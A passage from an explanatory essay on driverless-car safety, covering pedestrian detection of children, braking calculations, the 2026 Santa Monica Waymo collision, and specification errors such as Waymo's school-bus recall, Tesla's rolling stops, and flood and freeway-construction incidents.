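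As this predicts, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) concluded that the best algorithms of the time did clearly worse on children. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) ran eight pedestrian detectors on four collections of street images and compared the miss rate, the share of people a detector failed to find, for children and adults. The rate was higher for children by an average of 20.14%, apparently in percentage points, so a detector that missed 30% of adults would miss about half the children. Children had a significantly higher miss rate in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image collection.

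The study links the gap to size. Neither the children nor the missed pedestrians ever took up more than 400 by 200 pixels in the images. That is suggestive, but the detectors may also miss children because the training data contains too few of them. If size is the whole explanation, the gap should close as the car gets nearer, but it may not if the cause is too little training data.

Newer comparisons of children with adults are hard to find, and recent work has looked at posture and partly hidden bodies instead. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested five pedestrian detectors and three versions of a general-purpose detector, YOLOv12, on a set of European street images. They measured the difference in detection rates between two groups, such as people with bent legs and people with straight legs. Hiding the joints of the lower body reduced detection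 more than hiding the upper body or the head. They did not sort people by age, but the result suggests that children near parked cars are at a disadvantage, because a car bonnet hides the lower body first and hides more of a child than of an adult.

None of these figures is the miss rate of a robotaxi, which records the same child many times a second and also has lidar. Misses in successive frames are not independent, because whatever hides a child in one frame usually still hides her in the next. If they were independent, a detector that missed a child in 40% of frames would miss her in ten frames in a row about once in 10,000 times. The true chance of ten misses in a row for that detector is somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 40%. Companies don't publish this figure for their cars. In 2026 NHTSA asked Waymo how its cars detect and classify children and groups of children, and the answer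 is blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

### Predicting a sudden movement

The simplest way to predict a person's path is to assume that they will keep moving at the same speed in the same direction. This method predicts that a child standing at the kerb will stay there. Adults usually give some warning before they cross, such as turning their heads or stepping up to the edge. A child chasing a ball may give none, and can be running at 3 metres per second within about a second.

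Modern systems therefore mostly use probabilistic prediction, in which a trained model produces several possible paths for each person and assigns each path a probability. The planner then compares possible speeds for the car. For each speed, it multiplies the harm on each path by that path's probability, sums the results, and adds a penalty for delay.

Suppose the model estimates a 0.5% chance that the child runs out, and slowing down would prevent a crash but add three seconds to the trip. The car should slow down if the software treats a crash as worse than 600 seconds of delay (3 ÷ 0.005), as any reasonable weighting would. If the estimated chance is one in ten million, the crash has to be treated as worse than 30 million seconds of delay, or nearly a year, and the answer depends on how badly the child would be hurt. The car's behaviour therefore depends on a very small probability, which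 engineers have to estimate from recordings in which hardly any children run out, and on how much weight somebody chooses to give a crash.

The MIT control theorist Domitilla Del Vecchio described a related problem in Muehlhauser's interview with her, *Domitilla del Vecchio on hybrid control for autonomous vehicles*. She and a co-author had built a system to prevent collisions at an intersection where some cars had human drivers. It relied on a capture set, roughly the set of situations from which the controller can no longer guarantee avoiding a crash, given what the other driver might do. The controller has to act before the cars enter that set.

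They used Gaussian distributions, or bell curves, to describe how drivers brake and accelerate. These curves give every acceleration some probability, however extreme. If the controller had to allow for all of them, the capture set would be unlimited, and the only safe course would be never to approach the intersection. The researchers therefore cut off the tails of the curves. Del Vecchio said this meant that there could still be rare instances in which the system cannot guarantee safety.

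Cutting a bell curve of children's speeds three standard deviations above the average omits about one case in 740. If a fleet passed 100,000 children on pavements in a day, about 135 of them would move faster than the model allowed for. Most would be running harmlessly along the pavement, but a few might be running into the road. The real number could be larger, because children mostly stand or walk and occasionally sprint, a pattern that a bell curve describes poorly.

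In experiments the system succeeded 96.9% of the time. Del Vecchio did not think the figure had to approach 100% when a human is driving, because car companies often accept a small share of collisions so that the system overrides the driver less often. She concluded that models of human behaviour should give a probability of safety instead of a guarantee. Her work concerned drivers, but the same argument applies to people outside cars.

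### What the brakes can do

When prediction fails, or a parked van has left nothing to predict, the car can still brake. Its speed when it reaches the child is

v = √(v₀² − 2a(d − v₀·t))

Here v₀ is the car's speed when the child appears, d is the distance to the child, t is the time before the brakes take effect, and a is the deceleration. The car travels v₀·t metres at speed v₀, then brakes over the rest of d. If the value under the root is negative, the car stops in time.

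The table uses assumed values of a = 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, and t = 0.2 seconds. The child appears 4.7 metres ahead, about the length of a family car.

| Speed when the child appears | Distance needed to stop | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 2.1 m | Stops in time |
| 15 mph | 4.2 m | Stops in time |
| 17 mph | 5.1 m | 6 mph |
| 20 mph | 6.8 m | 13 mph |
| 25 mph | 10.0 m | 21 mph |

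Raising the car's speed from 17 to 20 mph more than doubles the impact speed. Braking over a given distance takes a fixed amount off the square of the speed, so the same braking takes off fewer miles per hour at higher speeds. A faster car also travels farther before it starts to brake, which leaves less distance for braking.

Reaction time matters just as much at this range, which gives driverless cars an advantage. A driver who takes a full second to react at 17 mph travels 7.6 metres before the brakes engage, and so hits the child without slowing at all.

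### Planning for a child nobody can see

The alternative to working with probabilities is to set limits on what other people might do and drive so that nothing within those limits can cause a crash. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* takes this approach with a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS assumes limits on how hard others brake and accelerate, and derives from them the distances that the car must keep. It also requires the car to allow for people it can't yet see. IEEE 2846, an engineering standard from 2022, lists the assumptions that a maker needs to state for such a model, such as the top speed of a pedestrian, but lets the maker choose the numbers.

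Those numbers matter a great deal. Suppose a taxi passes a row of parked cars and leaves a gap of g metres between them and its own path. A hidden child who moves at u metres per second needs g/u seconds to cross the gap. To be sure of standing still by then, wherever along the row the child comes out, the taxi must keep its speed below

v₀ = a(g/u − t)

With the same braking and reaction time as before, the highest safe speeds are:

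| Gap beside the parked cars | Child walks (1.4 m/s) | Child runs (3 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 9 mph | 2 mph |
| 2 m | 22 mph | 8 mph |

A self-driving taxi is usable if its maker assumes that children walk, but if the maker assumes that they run, the taxi has to creep past every parked car in the city unless it can move over. An extra metre of space more than triples the speed at which the taxi can safely pass when a child might run out, but many streets don't have that much room.

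A limit of this kind works like Del Vecchio's cutoff on the bell curve, and it also leaves some cases uncovered. If the carmaker assumes a top speed of 1.4 m/s and a child runs at 3 m/s, the car can obey every rule and still hit her. Under RSS, the car would not be responsible for that crash, though a parent or a court might disagree.

The same arithmetic shows where an inevitable collision state begins. At 17 mph, on the assumed values, braking alone can't prevent a collision with a child less than 5.1 metres ahead. Swerving might, but a queue of cars on one side and a kerb on the other leave little room for it. If the child is hidden, the car can enter this state before any sensor could detect her. Only driving more slowly or farther from the parked cars beforehand could have helped.

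Goodall explains why a car can't treat every possible danger as a real one. His example is a driver who races up to a stationary queue and turns into an empty lane at the last moment. Until the driver turns, the manoeuvre looks identical to an imminent rear-end crash. A car that had to guarantee safety would need to evade many such drivers every day, which he calls impractical and dangerous. Children walking along the kerb pose a similar problem, because almost none of them run out.

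### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the best public account, draws on video from a school camera and from the car. The weather was clear and the road dry. The car had just dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school and turned left onto 24th Street.

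Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one through the right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo. She went round the front of that vehicle and ran across the road behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a very large SUV. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but struck her near its front right headlight, so she had already crossed most of its width. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb. The police first said nobody was injured, according to Fox News' *Autonomous Waymo vehicle strikes student near elementary school in Santa Monica, California* (2026), but the NTSB reports minor injuries that did not require an ambulance.

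NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the regulator's own investigation, describes the child running from behind a double-parked SUV, with several other double-parked vehicles, other children and a crossing guard nearby. The NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign instead, though both agencies may be describing the same row of cars. Either way, the row hid the girl, and there were plenty of signs that school was about to start.

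Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and cut the car's speed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Those speeds match the third row of the braking table, where the child appears at 4.7 metres. That distance is calculated from the assumed braking and reaction time, and nobody has published a measured one. If Waymo's account is right, the system detected her promptly, so the gap in the detection studies had little to do with this crash.

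Waymo also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. The model is called NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". According to the survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), the modelled driver responds after a delay that depends on how surprising the event is, then brakes with steadily increasing force up to a maximum, and can also swerve. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) adds that the delay is statistically fitted to the responses of human drivers who had their eyes on the road. The more abruptly a conflict develops, the sooner the modelled driver responds.

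The model looks like a demanding test of reactions. If the modelled human started at 17 mph and braked as hard as the car in the table, they would have had to respond in under half a second to slow to 14 mph before hitting the girl. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) argues that older methods tend to make humans too slow in fast-developing situations, and correcting for that makes the model harder for Waymo's own car to beat. Although the model is Waymo's, there is no obvious sign that the company made it easy to beat.

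The main objection is to the car's speed of 17 mph. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Philip Koopman said that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off or taken another route, and so would not have needed a panic stop. He pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* compares two standards: a driver who is always attentive and never tired, and one who slows down on seeing such a scene because a child might run out.

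Waymo's testing paper calls its method "responder-only", meaning that it tests how the car responds to a conflict that someone else has started. Waymo did not intend it to judge how fast the car should have been going when the conflict began. Waymo says it combines this test with other criteria, so it may judge approach speed elsewhere, but the 14 mph figure doesn't show whether the car approached too fast. From 10 mph, the modelled driver, who responds in just under half a second, would stop in about 3.3 metres without touching the girl.

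However, a human driver who approached at 10 mph but took a full second to react would have hit her at about 9 mph, which is worse than what the Waymo did. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco said that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in a school zone, and that the collision would have been a lot more severe at a higher speed. The car probably did brake better than a person would have, as Waymo claims, but it probably should also have been going more slowly, as Koopman argues.

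Waymo's two speeds can be used to work out how much slower the car would have had to be going to avoid hitting the girl. Braking took the car from 17 mph to 6, which reduced the square of its speed by 17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is 15.9. A car doing 15.9 mph that braked equally hard over the same distance would have stopped just short of her. This holds for any steady braking force. It assumes that she would have appeared at the same distance, although a slower car would have been somewhere else on the street when she ran out. But since the headlight hit her when she was nearly across, even a short delay might have let her get clear.

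The speed limit is close to that figure. According to the NTSB, the crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was likely breaking the 15 mph limit moments earlier. That is possible, but the NTSB has not said so, and the car could have reached its speed legally. Going from 15 mph at the end of the zone to 17 mph when the girl appeared would have taken a gentle acceleration of less than 1 m/s². The car had also just turned at a stop sign and was probably still picking up speed. If so, it stayed within the speed limit but was speeding up as it passed a row of stopped cars outside a school.

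Neither investigation has produced a public finding. The NTSB's account, dated 3 March 2026, is still preliminary and gives no probable cause. NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. In November 2026, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) mentioned the January evaluation as separate from a new inquiry into how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, and Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026) described the January evaluation as still under way.

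### Who decides the right speed near a school

NHTSA is asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. It also expects to examine the system's "intended behavior in school zones and neighboring areas", which the specification defines. If Waymo's requirements allowed 17 mph past that queue, every part of the car may have worked as its makers intended.

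The law does not settle what the requirement should be. The limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, so the Waymo was 8 mph below it. According to the braking table, a car at the limit would have hit the girl at about 21 mph. Goodall argues that traffic laws are nowhere near specific enough to make a computer behave reasonably, because it would need exact definitions of words like "obstruction" and "safe". "Appropriate caution" has the same problem. An experienced driver knows roughly what it means outside a school at half past eight, but a programmer needs a speed, a distance, and a rule for when they apply.

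Several rules are available, and they lead to quite different cars:

- Obey the posted limit. This is easy to check, and it would have permitted a much worse crash than the one that happened.
- Keep to 15 mph for some distance past the end of the 15 mph zone. On Waymo's figures this would probably have been enough in Santa Monica.
- Set the speed by the gap to any vehicle that could hide a child. For a running child and a gap of 2 metres, that means about 8 mph.
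- Stay away at drop-off and pick-up times. School districts in Atlanta and Austin have asked Waymo for this, as Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports, although their complaint was about cars passing stopped school buses.

The last rule would change the car's ODD. Waymo's crash report, copied on the tracking site behind Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), marks the Santa Monica crash as within the ODD, so Waymo had already decided that its cars could be on that street at that hour.

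Driving 100 metres near a school at 10 mph instead of 17 adds only about nine seconds to a trip. Slowing down wherever a child might be hidden adds far more time, because almost any parked car could hide one. A five-kilometre journey takes 7.5 minutes at 25 mph and nearly 19 at 10 mph. A sensible requirement therefore has to specify when the extra caution starts and stops, which is harder to write than a speed limit.

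A boundary on a map is the simplest trigger, but in Santa Monica the car was 40 feet past the boundary and there were still children there. Other possible triggers are things a careful driver would notice, such as a crossing guard, a queue of cars with their doors opening, or a group of children on the pavement. The car has to recognise what these cues mean as well as detect them. NHTSA asked Waymo how it identifies and maps school zones, how it determines the speed limit in them, whether its approach varies from place to place, and why it designed the system that way. Waymo's answers are blank in the public copy too.

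The Santa Monica crash may belong to both halves of Shladover's ranking. A slow car with good brakes can mostly manage an event like the girl's sudden run, but only if someone has first specified the low speed.

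## Specification errors, where the required behaviour is wrong or incomplete

The makers of a driverless car have to decide many things before it can drive, such as the right speed outside a school. If they decide badly, the car can do exactly what they required and still be unsafe.

Specification errors are hard to identify from a car's behaviour alone. If a taxi drives past a stopped school bus, it may have failed to recognise the bus, recognised it but followed a bad rule, or followed a good rule after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. Video from the street would look much the same in each case, so identifying a specification error requires evidence of what the makers intended the car to do.

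### From traffic law to a formula

Most required behaviour starts with traffic law, which somebody has to make exact enough for a computer. One way is to rewrite it in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G p means that p is always true, F p means that p eventually becomes true, and p U q means that p stays true until q becomes true. Metric temporal logic adds time limits, so F[0,3] p means that p becomes true within three seconds.

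*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), by Sebastian Maierhofer and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, expresses German motorway rules as logical formulas. The German traffic code was not precise enough by itself, so the researchers also drew on the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and on court decisions. They then checked the formulas automatically against the recorded paths of more than 2,500 vehicles.

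The rule for school buses sounds simple. According to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), all 50 US states require drivers to halt for a stopped school bus with flashing red lights and its stop arm out. In Texas, section 545.066 of the Transportation Code applies to drivers approaching from either direction. They have to stop before they reach the bus, and may not go on until the bus moves off, its driver signals them to proceed, or its signal goes off. A first attempt at a formula might be:

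G( (bus_stopped ∧ red_on ∧ same_road ∧ before_bus) → (before_bus W release) )

release = bus_moving ∨ driver_waves ∨ ¬red_on

This means that whenever a bus on the same road has stopped with its red lights on, and the car has not yet reached it, the car stays short of the bus until one of the three release conditions holds. W is a weaker "until" that doesn't require any of those conditions ever to hold.

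This formula is incomplete. Texas law requires the car to stop, but the formula only forbids it to pass, so a taxi could satisfy it while approaching the children at walking pace. Adding a condition that the speed reaches zero within T seconds would fix this, but someone would have to choose T.

Medians make "same_road" difficult to define. In Texas, oncoming drivers don't have to stop for a stopped school bus if a physical barrier or a strip closed to vehicles divides the road, but a left-turn lane doesn't count as a divider. In California, they don't have to stop on any road with at least two lanes in each direction. A fleet therefore needs a different definition in each state, and a map that records what separates the two halves of every street. Georgia's legislators mistakenly changed the law in 2018 to let oncoming drivers pass a bus across a turning lane, and had to close the loophole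 early the next year.

A car also can't satisfy the formula if the lights come on when it is nearly at the bus. At 35 mph, with the braking and reaction time assumed earlier for the child in the road, it needs about 18 metres to stop. With comfortable braking at 3 m/s², it needs about 44 metres. So the specification needs an exception for a car that can't stop in time, and a rule for how hard to brake when the bus is between 18 and 44 metres ahead.

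It is also not obvious when a school bus stop begins and ends. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about school buses, the regulator distinguished between buses that were preparing to load, for instance by starting to extend the stop arm, buses that were loading, and buses that were finishing, and asked about cars passing in any of these phases. A rule that depends only on the red lights may treat the preparing and finishing phases differently from a rule that depends on the arm.

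Before moving off again, the car also has to recognise when the bus driver is waving it on rather than waving to a child. When the red lights go off, the formula lets the car move even if a child is still crossing, so a separate rule has to keep it stopped. If a bus breaks down with its red lights on, the formula keeps the car waiting until someone turns them off.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025 that shows another gap. A Waymo car came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus, stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, past children getting off, and down the left side past the stop arm. A rule written for cars that follow or meet a bus may not clearly cover a car that arrives from the side. Waymo told reporters that the bus was partly blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the lights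 and stop sign weren't visible from there. If that's right, the car had no evidence that "red_on" was true. A more cautious specification would treat a stopped school bus as loading until the car can see that it isn't.

### Ranking rules that conflict

A driverless car has to follow many rules at once, and some of them conflict. For example, a driverless taxi might be required to wait for a school bus and also not to block buses. If it has stopped in the bus's path, it can't do both.

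Andrea Censi and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy proposed a way to settle such conflicts in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each possible action gets a violation score for each rule, which is zero if the action complies and higher the worse it breaks the rule. A rulebook is a set of such rules ordered by priority. One action is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it scores worse, there is a higher-priority rule on which it scores better.

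For the taxi, waiting might score 0 for passing a school bus and 20 for blocking a priority vehicle, one point for each second. Driving on would score 1 and 0. The taxi waits if the school-bus rule has priority and drives past the bus if the order is reversed, although neither rule has changed. The order may also be partial, with some pairs of rules left unranked. If these two rules are unranked, neither action is better, and the choice depends on how the software handles ties.

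A strict ranking ignores the size of a violation, so the taxi would still wait if it were blocking an ambulance for 20 minutes. Many planners therefore add up weighted penalties instead. If the penalty is 1 for each second of blocking and 1,000 for passing a school bus, the taxi waits for nearly 17 minutes and then goes. This handles the broken-down bus, but a long enough delay can also justify driving past children. The weight of 1,000 is part of the specification, even if an engineer thinks of it as tuning.

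### Behaviour learned from examples and rewards

A learned planner may have no written rule about school buses. Koopman and Wagner ask where the requirements for machine learning are, and the usual answer is that they are in the training examples or the reward.

In imitation learning, engineers train a model on recordings of people driving until its choices resemble theirs, so it learns their bad habits along with their good ones. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a morning in Austin when six vehicles passed the same stopped school bus. One was a Waymo with nobody inside. The other five, which the NTSB calls passenger vehicles, probably had human drivers. If so, a model that copied the traffic in that scene would have learned mostly to pass stopped school buses.

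Engineers can leave out examples of bad driving or give the good ones more weight, but then they need a rule for which examples are good, and that rule ends up containing much of the specification they hoped to avoid writing. Stop signs are a clear case, because very few people stop completely at them. In 2023, when Elon Musk showed a version of FSD trained largely on human driving, he said Tesla had to seek out examples of drivers who stopped completely.

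In reinforcement learning, a reward specifies the required behaviour. The model drives in simulation, gains points for good outcomes and loses them for bad ones, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more. Suppose it earns one point per metre and loses 200 for passing a stopped school bus. If the bus stops for 30 seconds and the car would otherwise drive at 10 metres per second, the car misses out on 300 points by waiting, so the model learns to pass the bus. Nobody wrote a requirement to do that, and every line of code may be correct, but the 200-point penalty is too small.

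In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Brad Knox and colleagues applied eight simple checks to published reward functions and found flaws in nearly all of them. The functions came from research papers, so these results are weak evidence about the rewards that robotaxi companies use, which are secret. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Yiren Lu and colleagues at Waymo combined imitation with rewards for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, which reduced failures in the most difficult scenes by more than 38%. Such rewards improve safety in general, but they can't teach the school-bus rule, because a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone isn't penalised.

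### Wrong, missing, ambiguous and conflicting requirements

Requirements can fail in different ways, and some are much easier to find than others:

| Kind of requirement | School-bus example | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The car may pass after waiting ten seconds. | Someone who knows the law reads it. |
| Missing | No rule covers a car that joins from a side street. | Engineers think of the situation, or it happens. |
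| Ambiguous | The car stops for a bus "on the same road", and nobody has defined a road with a turning lane. | Writing the rule as a formula forces a choice. |
| Conflicting | The car waits for school buses and never blocks a bus, with no ranking. | Software searches for a situation in which no action satisfies both. |

Formal logic helps most with ambiguous and conflicting requirements but does little about wrong or missing ones. If a rule wrongly allows passing after ten seconds, a program can still produce a valid proof that the car obeys it. For learned systems, even the help with ambiguity and conflict mostly disappears, since a set of recordings can contain thousands of contradictory examples without anyone noticing.

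### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla made a clear specification error when it deliberately allowed its FSD Beta software to drive without stopping through junctions that have stop signs on every road. Drivers often do this, and Americans call it a rolling stop. Tesla first released the feature in October 2020 and filed a recall of 53,822 cars because of it in January 2022.

Tesla's recall report listed the conditions under which the software let a car go through a junction without stopping completely. The car had to be travelling below 5.6 mph, with enough visibility and no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists detected near the junction. Every road entering the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car was to stop completely.

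That specification is fairly careful. Its 5.6 mph threshold is 2.5 metres per second, a round number in the units engineers use, which suggests that somebody chose it. Nothing in Tesla's account suggests that a camera missed a stop sign or that the code applied the threshold incorrectly. The software did what Tesla had specified, but American traffic law requires a full stop.

Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the feature, and Musk said there had been no safety issue because the car only rolled on slowly when the way was clear. NHTSA held that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash. Both could be right, since a rolling stop is harmless nearly every time but dangerous when the cameras fail to detect a cyclist. Some of Tesla's customers probably liked the feature, so in Rushby's terms the requirement may have matched what the customer wanted, but a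 car on a public road also has to satisfy other road users.

After two meetings with NHTSA, Tesla agreed to remove the feature and did so with a software update. Finding the error required no investigation because Tesla had written the behaviour down, and fixing it only meant changing the requirement.

### Waymo's cars and school buses

In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

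Waymo had designed its system to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could determine that the car might be impeding that bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car out of the way. In effect, the software allowed the car to stop waiting for a reason that doesn't exist in the law.

The feature was not new, but according to Waymo the behaviour appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts what other road users intend. The software then began to classify the car as being in the way during school-bus stops. The bad ranking had apparently been there all along, and the change to intent prediction exposed it. The case is therefore also partly about how components interact.

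Waymo's fix is the best evidence that the ranking was at fault. The company said its updated software no longer prioritises moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. This fits an error in which the earlier software ranked two reasonable requirements in the wrong order. Some doubt remains because Waymo hasn't disclosed whether its written requirements had the order right and the software departed from them. It also hasn't said whether an engineer set the order or a model learned it.

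Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October, and the company updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour, the last on 14 November, and of no collisions.

In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November, the school district's lawyers counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo's assurance on 5 November that updates were in place. In one of those five, a car drove past a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee compliance. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo refused.

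The five violations are weaker evidence against the fix than they seem, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November and some of the cars may have had the old software. Later violations are harder to explain this way. The district reported a 20th citation by 1 December, and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives a total of 24 violations by mid-January 2026. Excluding the holidays, that increase is still roughly one a week.

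It's also doubtful that one cause explains all the earlier violations. Austin counted 19, schools in Atlanta counted six, and Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the faulty ranking. The numbers don't have to match, because not every violation leads to a citation, but some of the remaining violations may have had other causes.

One of the January violations involved a mistake by a remote worker. According to the NTSB, an unoccupied Waymo was heading east on East Oltorf Street in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on January 12 when it met a westbound school bus picking up students. The street has two lanes each way and a left-turn lane, so Texas law required the car to stop. It was the first vehicle to stop, and it then sent a question to remote assistance, whose staff answer driverless cars' questions but don't steer them: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered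 "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

The car had stopped where the law required it to, and the agent's answer was wrong, so the immediate cause was a remote assistance error. Fixing the ranking of priority vehicles would not have prevented it. The specification may also be at fault, depending on what Waymo requires the car to do when an agent's answer conflicts with its sensors. NHTSA had raised this issue in its December letter, when it requested the criteria that let either the system or a remote agent decide to proceed past a stopped bus. The NTSB hasn't determined a probable cause.

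Waymo's general defence is that its cars do better than people. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week and that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 violations a year. Comparing that figure with Waymo's 24 requires knowing how many stopped buses each group met. NHTSA asked Waymo for each vehicle's number of encounters. Without that data, the claim that Waymo does better than human drivers around school buses is plausible but unproven.

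On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

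"A majority" is hard to interpret without a total. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and almost a year has passed since, so more incidents after the fix could still mean a lower rate. Waymo told Reuters, in the report carried by The Straits Times, that it had received no citations since March 2026. This suggests improvement, although schools were closed for nearly three of those months and a car can illegally pass a school bus without being cited.

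The causes of the later incidents are mostly undisclosed. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes NHTSA's aim of identifying "the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports". The causes might include more wrong answers from remote agents, buses whose signals the cars couldn't see, or further gaps in the rules. The evidence therefore supports a specification error for the behaviour that Waymo recalled in 2025, but doesn't yet support any single explanation for the later violations.

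### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio, on a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected the water and classed it as potentially impassable, but only slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled the software in 3,791 vehicles because the cars "may slow but not stop" for such water on faster roads.

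Waymo left the field for the cause blank in its filing, and several explanations fit. Waymo may have required its cars only to slow down for possible floods, which would be a specification error. It may instead have required them to stop once the system was confident enough of a flood, and the system was not confident enough, which would be a perception problem. Or the planner may have failed to carry out a correct instruction to stop, which would be a design or coding fault.

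The reference to faster roads is a small clue to why the software was required to slow rather than stop. Stopping suddenly at 40 mph can cause a rear-end crash, and puddles are much more common than floods, so an engineer might reasonably have decided that slowing was safer when the depth of the water was uncertain. If so, the requirement was a compromise that fails in deep water. But the restriction to faster roads may equally reflect where Waymo thought the danger was greatest, since shallow water at low speed is less of a threat.

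A good rule for floods is also unusually hard to write. The danger depends mostly on how deep the water is and how fast it flows. A foot of moving water can carry away a small car. Cameras and lidar can find the water's surface but can't easily measure its depth, so a requirement to stop for water deeper than a foot would be useless to the car, even though a person would understand it. The makers have to base the rule on something the car can observe, such as how much of the kerb or a parked car's wheels is under water, or have the car compare the water's surface with a stored map of the road's height.

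On the day of the incident, Waymo introduced an interim remedy that used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving where and when there was a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This narrows the operational design domain (ODD) but does not change how the car responds to water. In acknowledging the recall, NHTSA (2026) noted that the permanent remedy was still under development and told Waymo to file an amended report describing it.

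Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that Waymo said nobody was hurt and that the event led it to review similar situations. The restrictions may not have been enough. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

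### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway cases involve at least two problems. In the first group, one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into planned construction zones. Waymo states in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars did not recognise the signs. By this account the failure was one of perception, though a map showing the planned closures might also have prevented the incidents.

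Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo said that the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. The wrong priority would be a specification error much like the one behind the school-bus recall, while the failure of recognition would be a perception problem. Waymo's statement leaves open which of these occurred in each car.

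Traffic cones show how the two can overlap. US guidance allows the cones along a closed lane on a 65 mph freeway to be up to 130 feet apart. A system that treats each cone as a separate object to avoid would have plenty of room to drive between them. It could detect every cone and still not recognise the closure, because it would need to treat the row of cones as a continuous barrier. Waymo hasn't said that its software works this way.

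The right priority isn't obvious either. If a lorry swerves at the taxi, an empty closed lane may be the best place to go, so avoiding a crash should rank above staying out of closed lanes. But in a strict rulebook, even the slightest measurable crash risk would then send the car through the cones. The rule needs a threshold for how serious the hazard must be, and a way to account for workers who might be in the closed lane. The wrong threshold would produce behaviour much like what Waymo described.

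Elliot Slade was in a Waymo that drove through a construction zone in May with police behind it. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that he told CBS San Francisco there were signs and lights and the car sped up. A passenger can't tell whether the software failed to detect the signs or prioritised something else.

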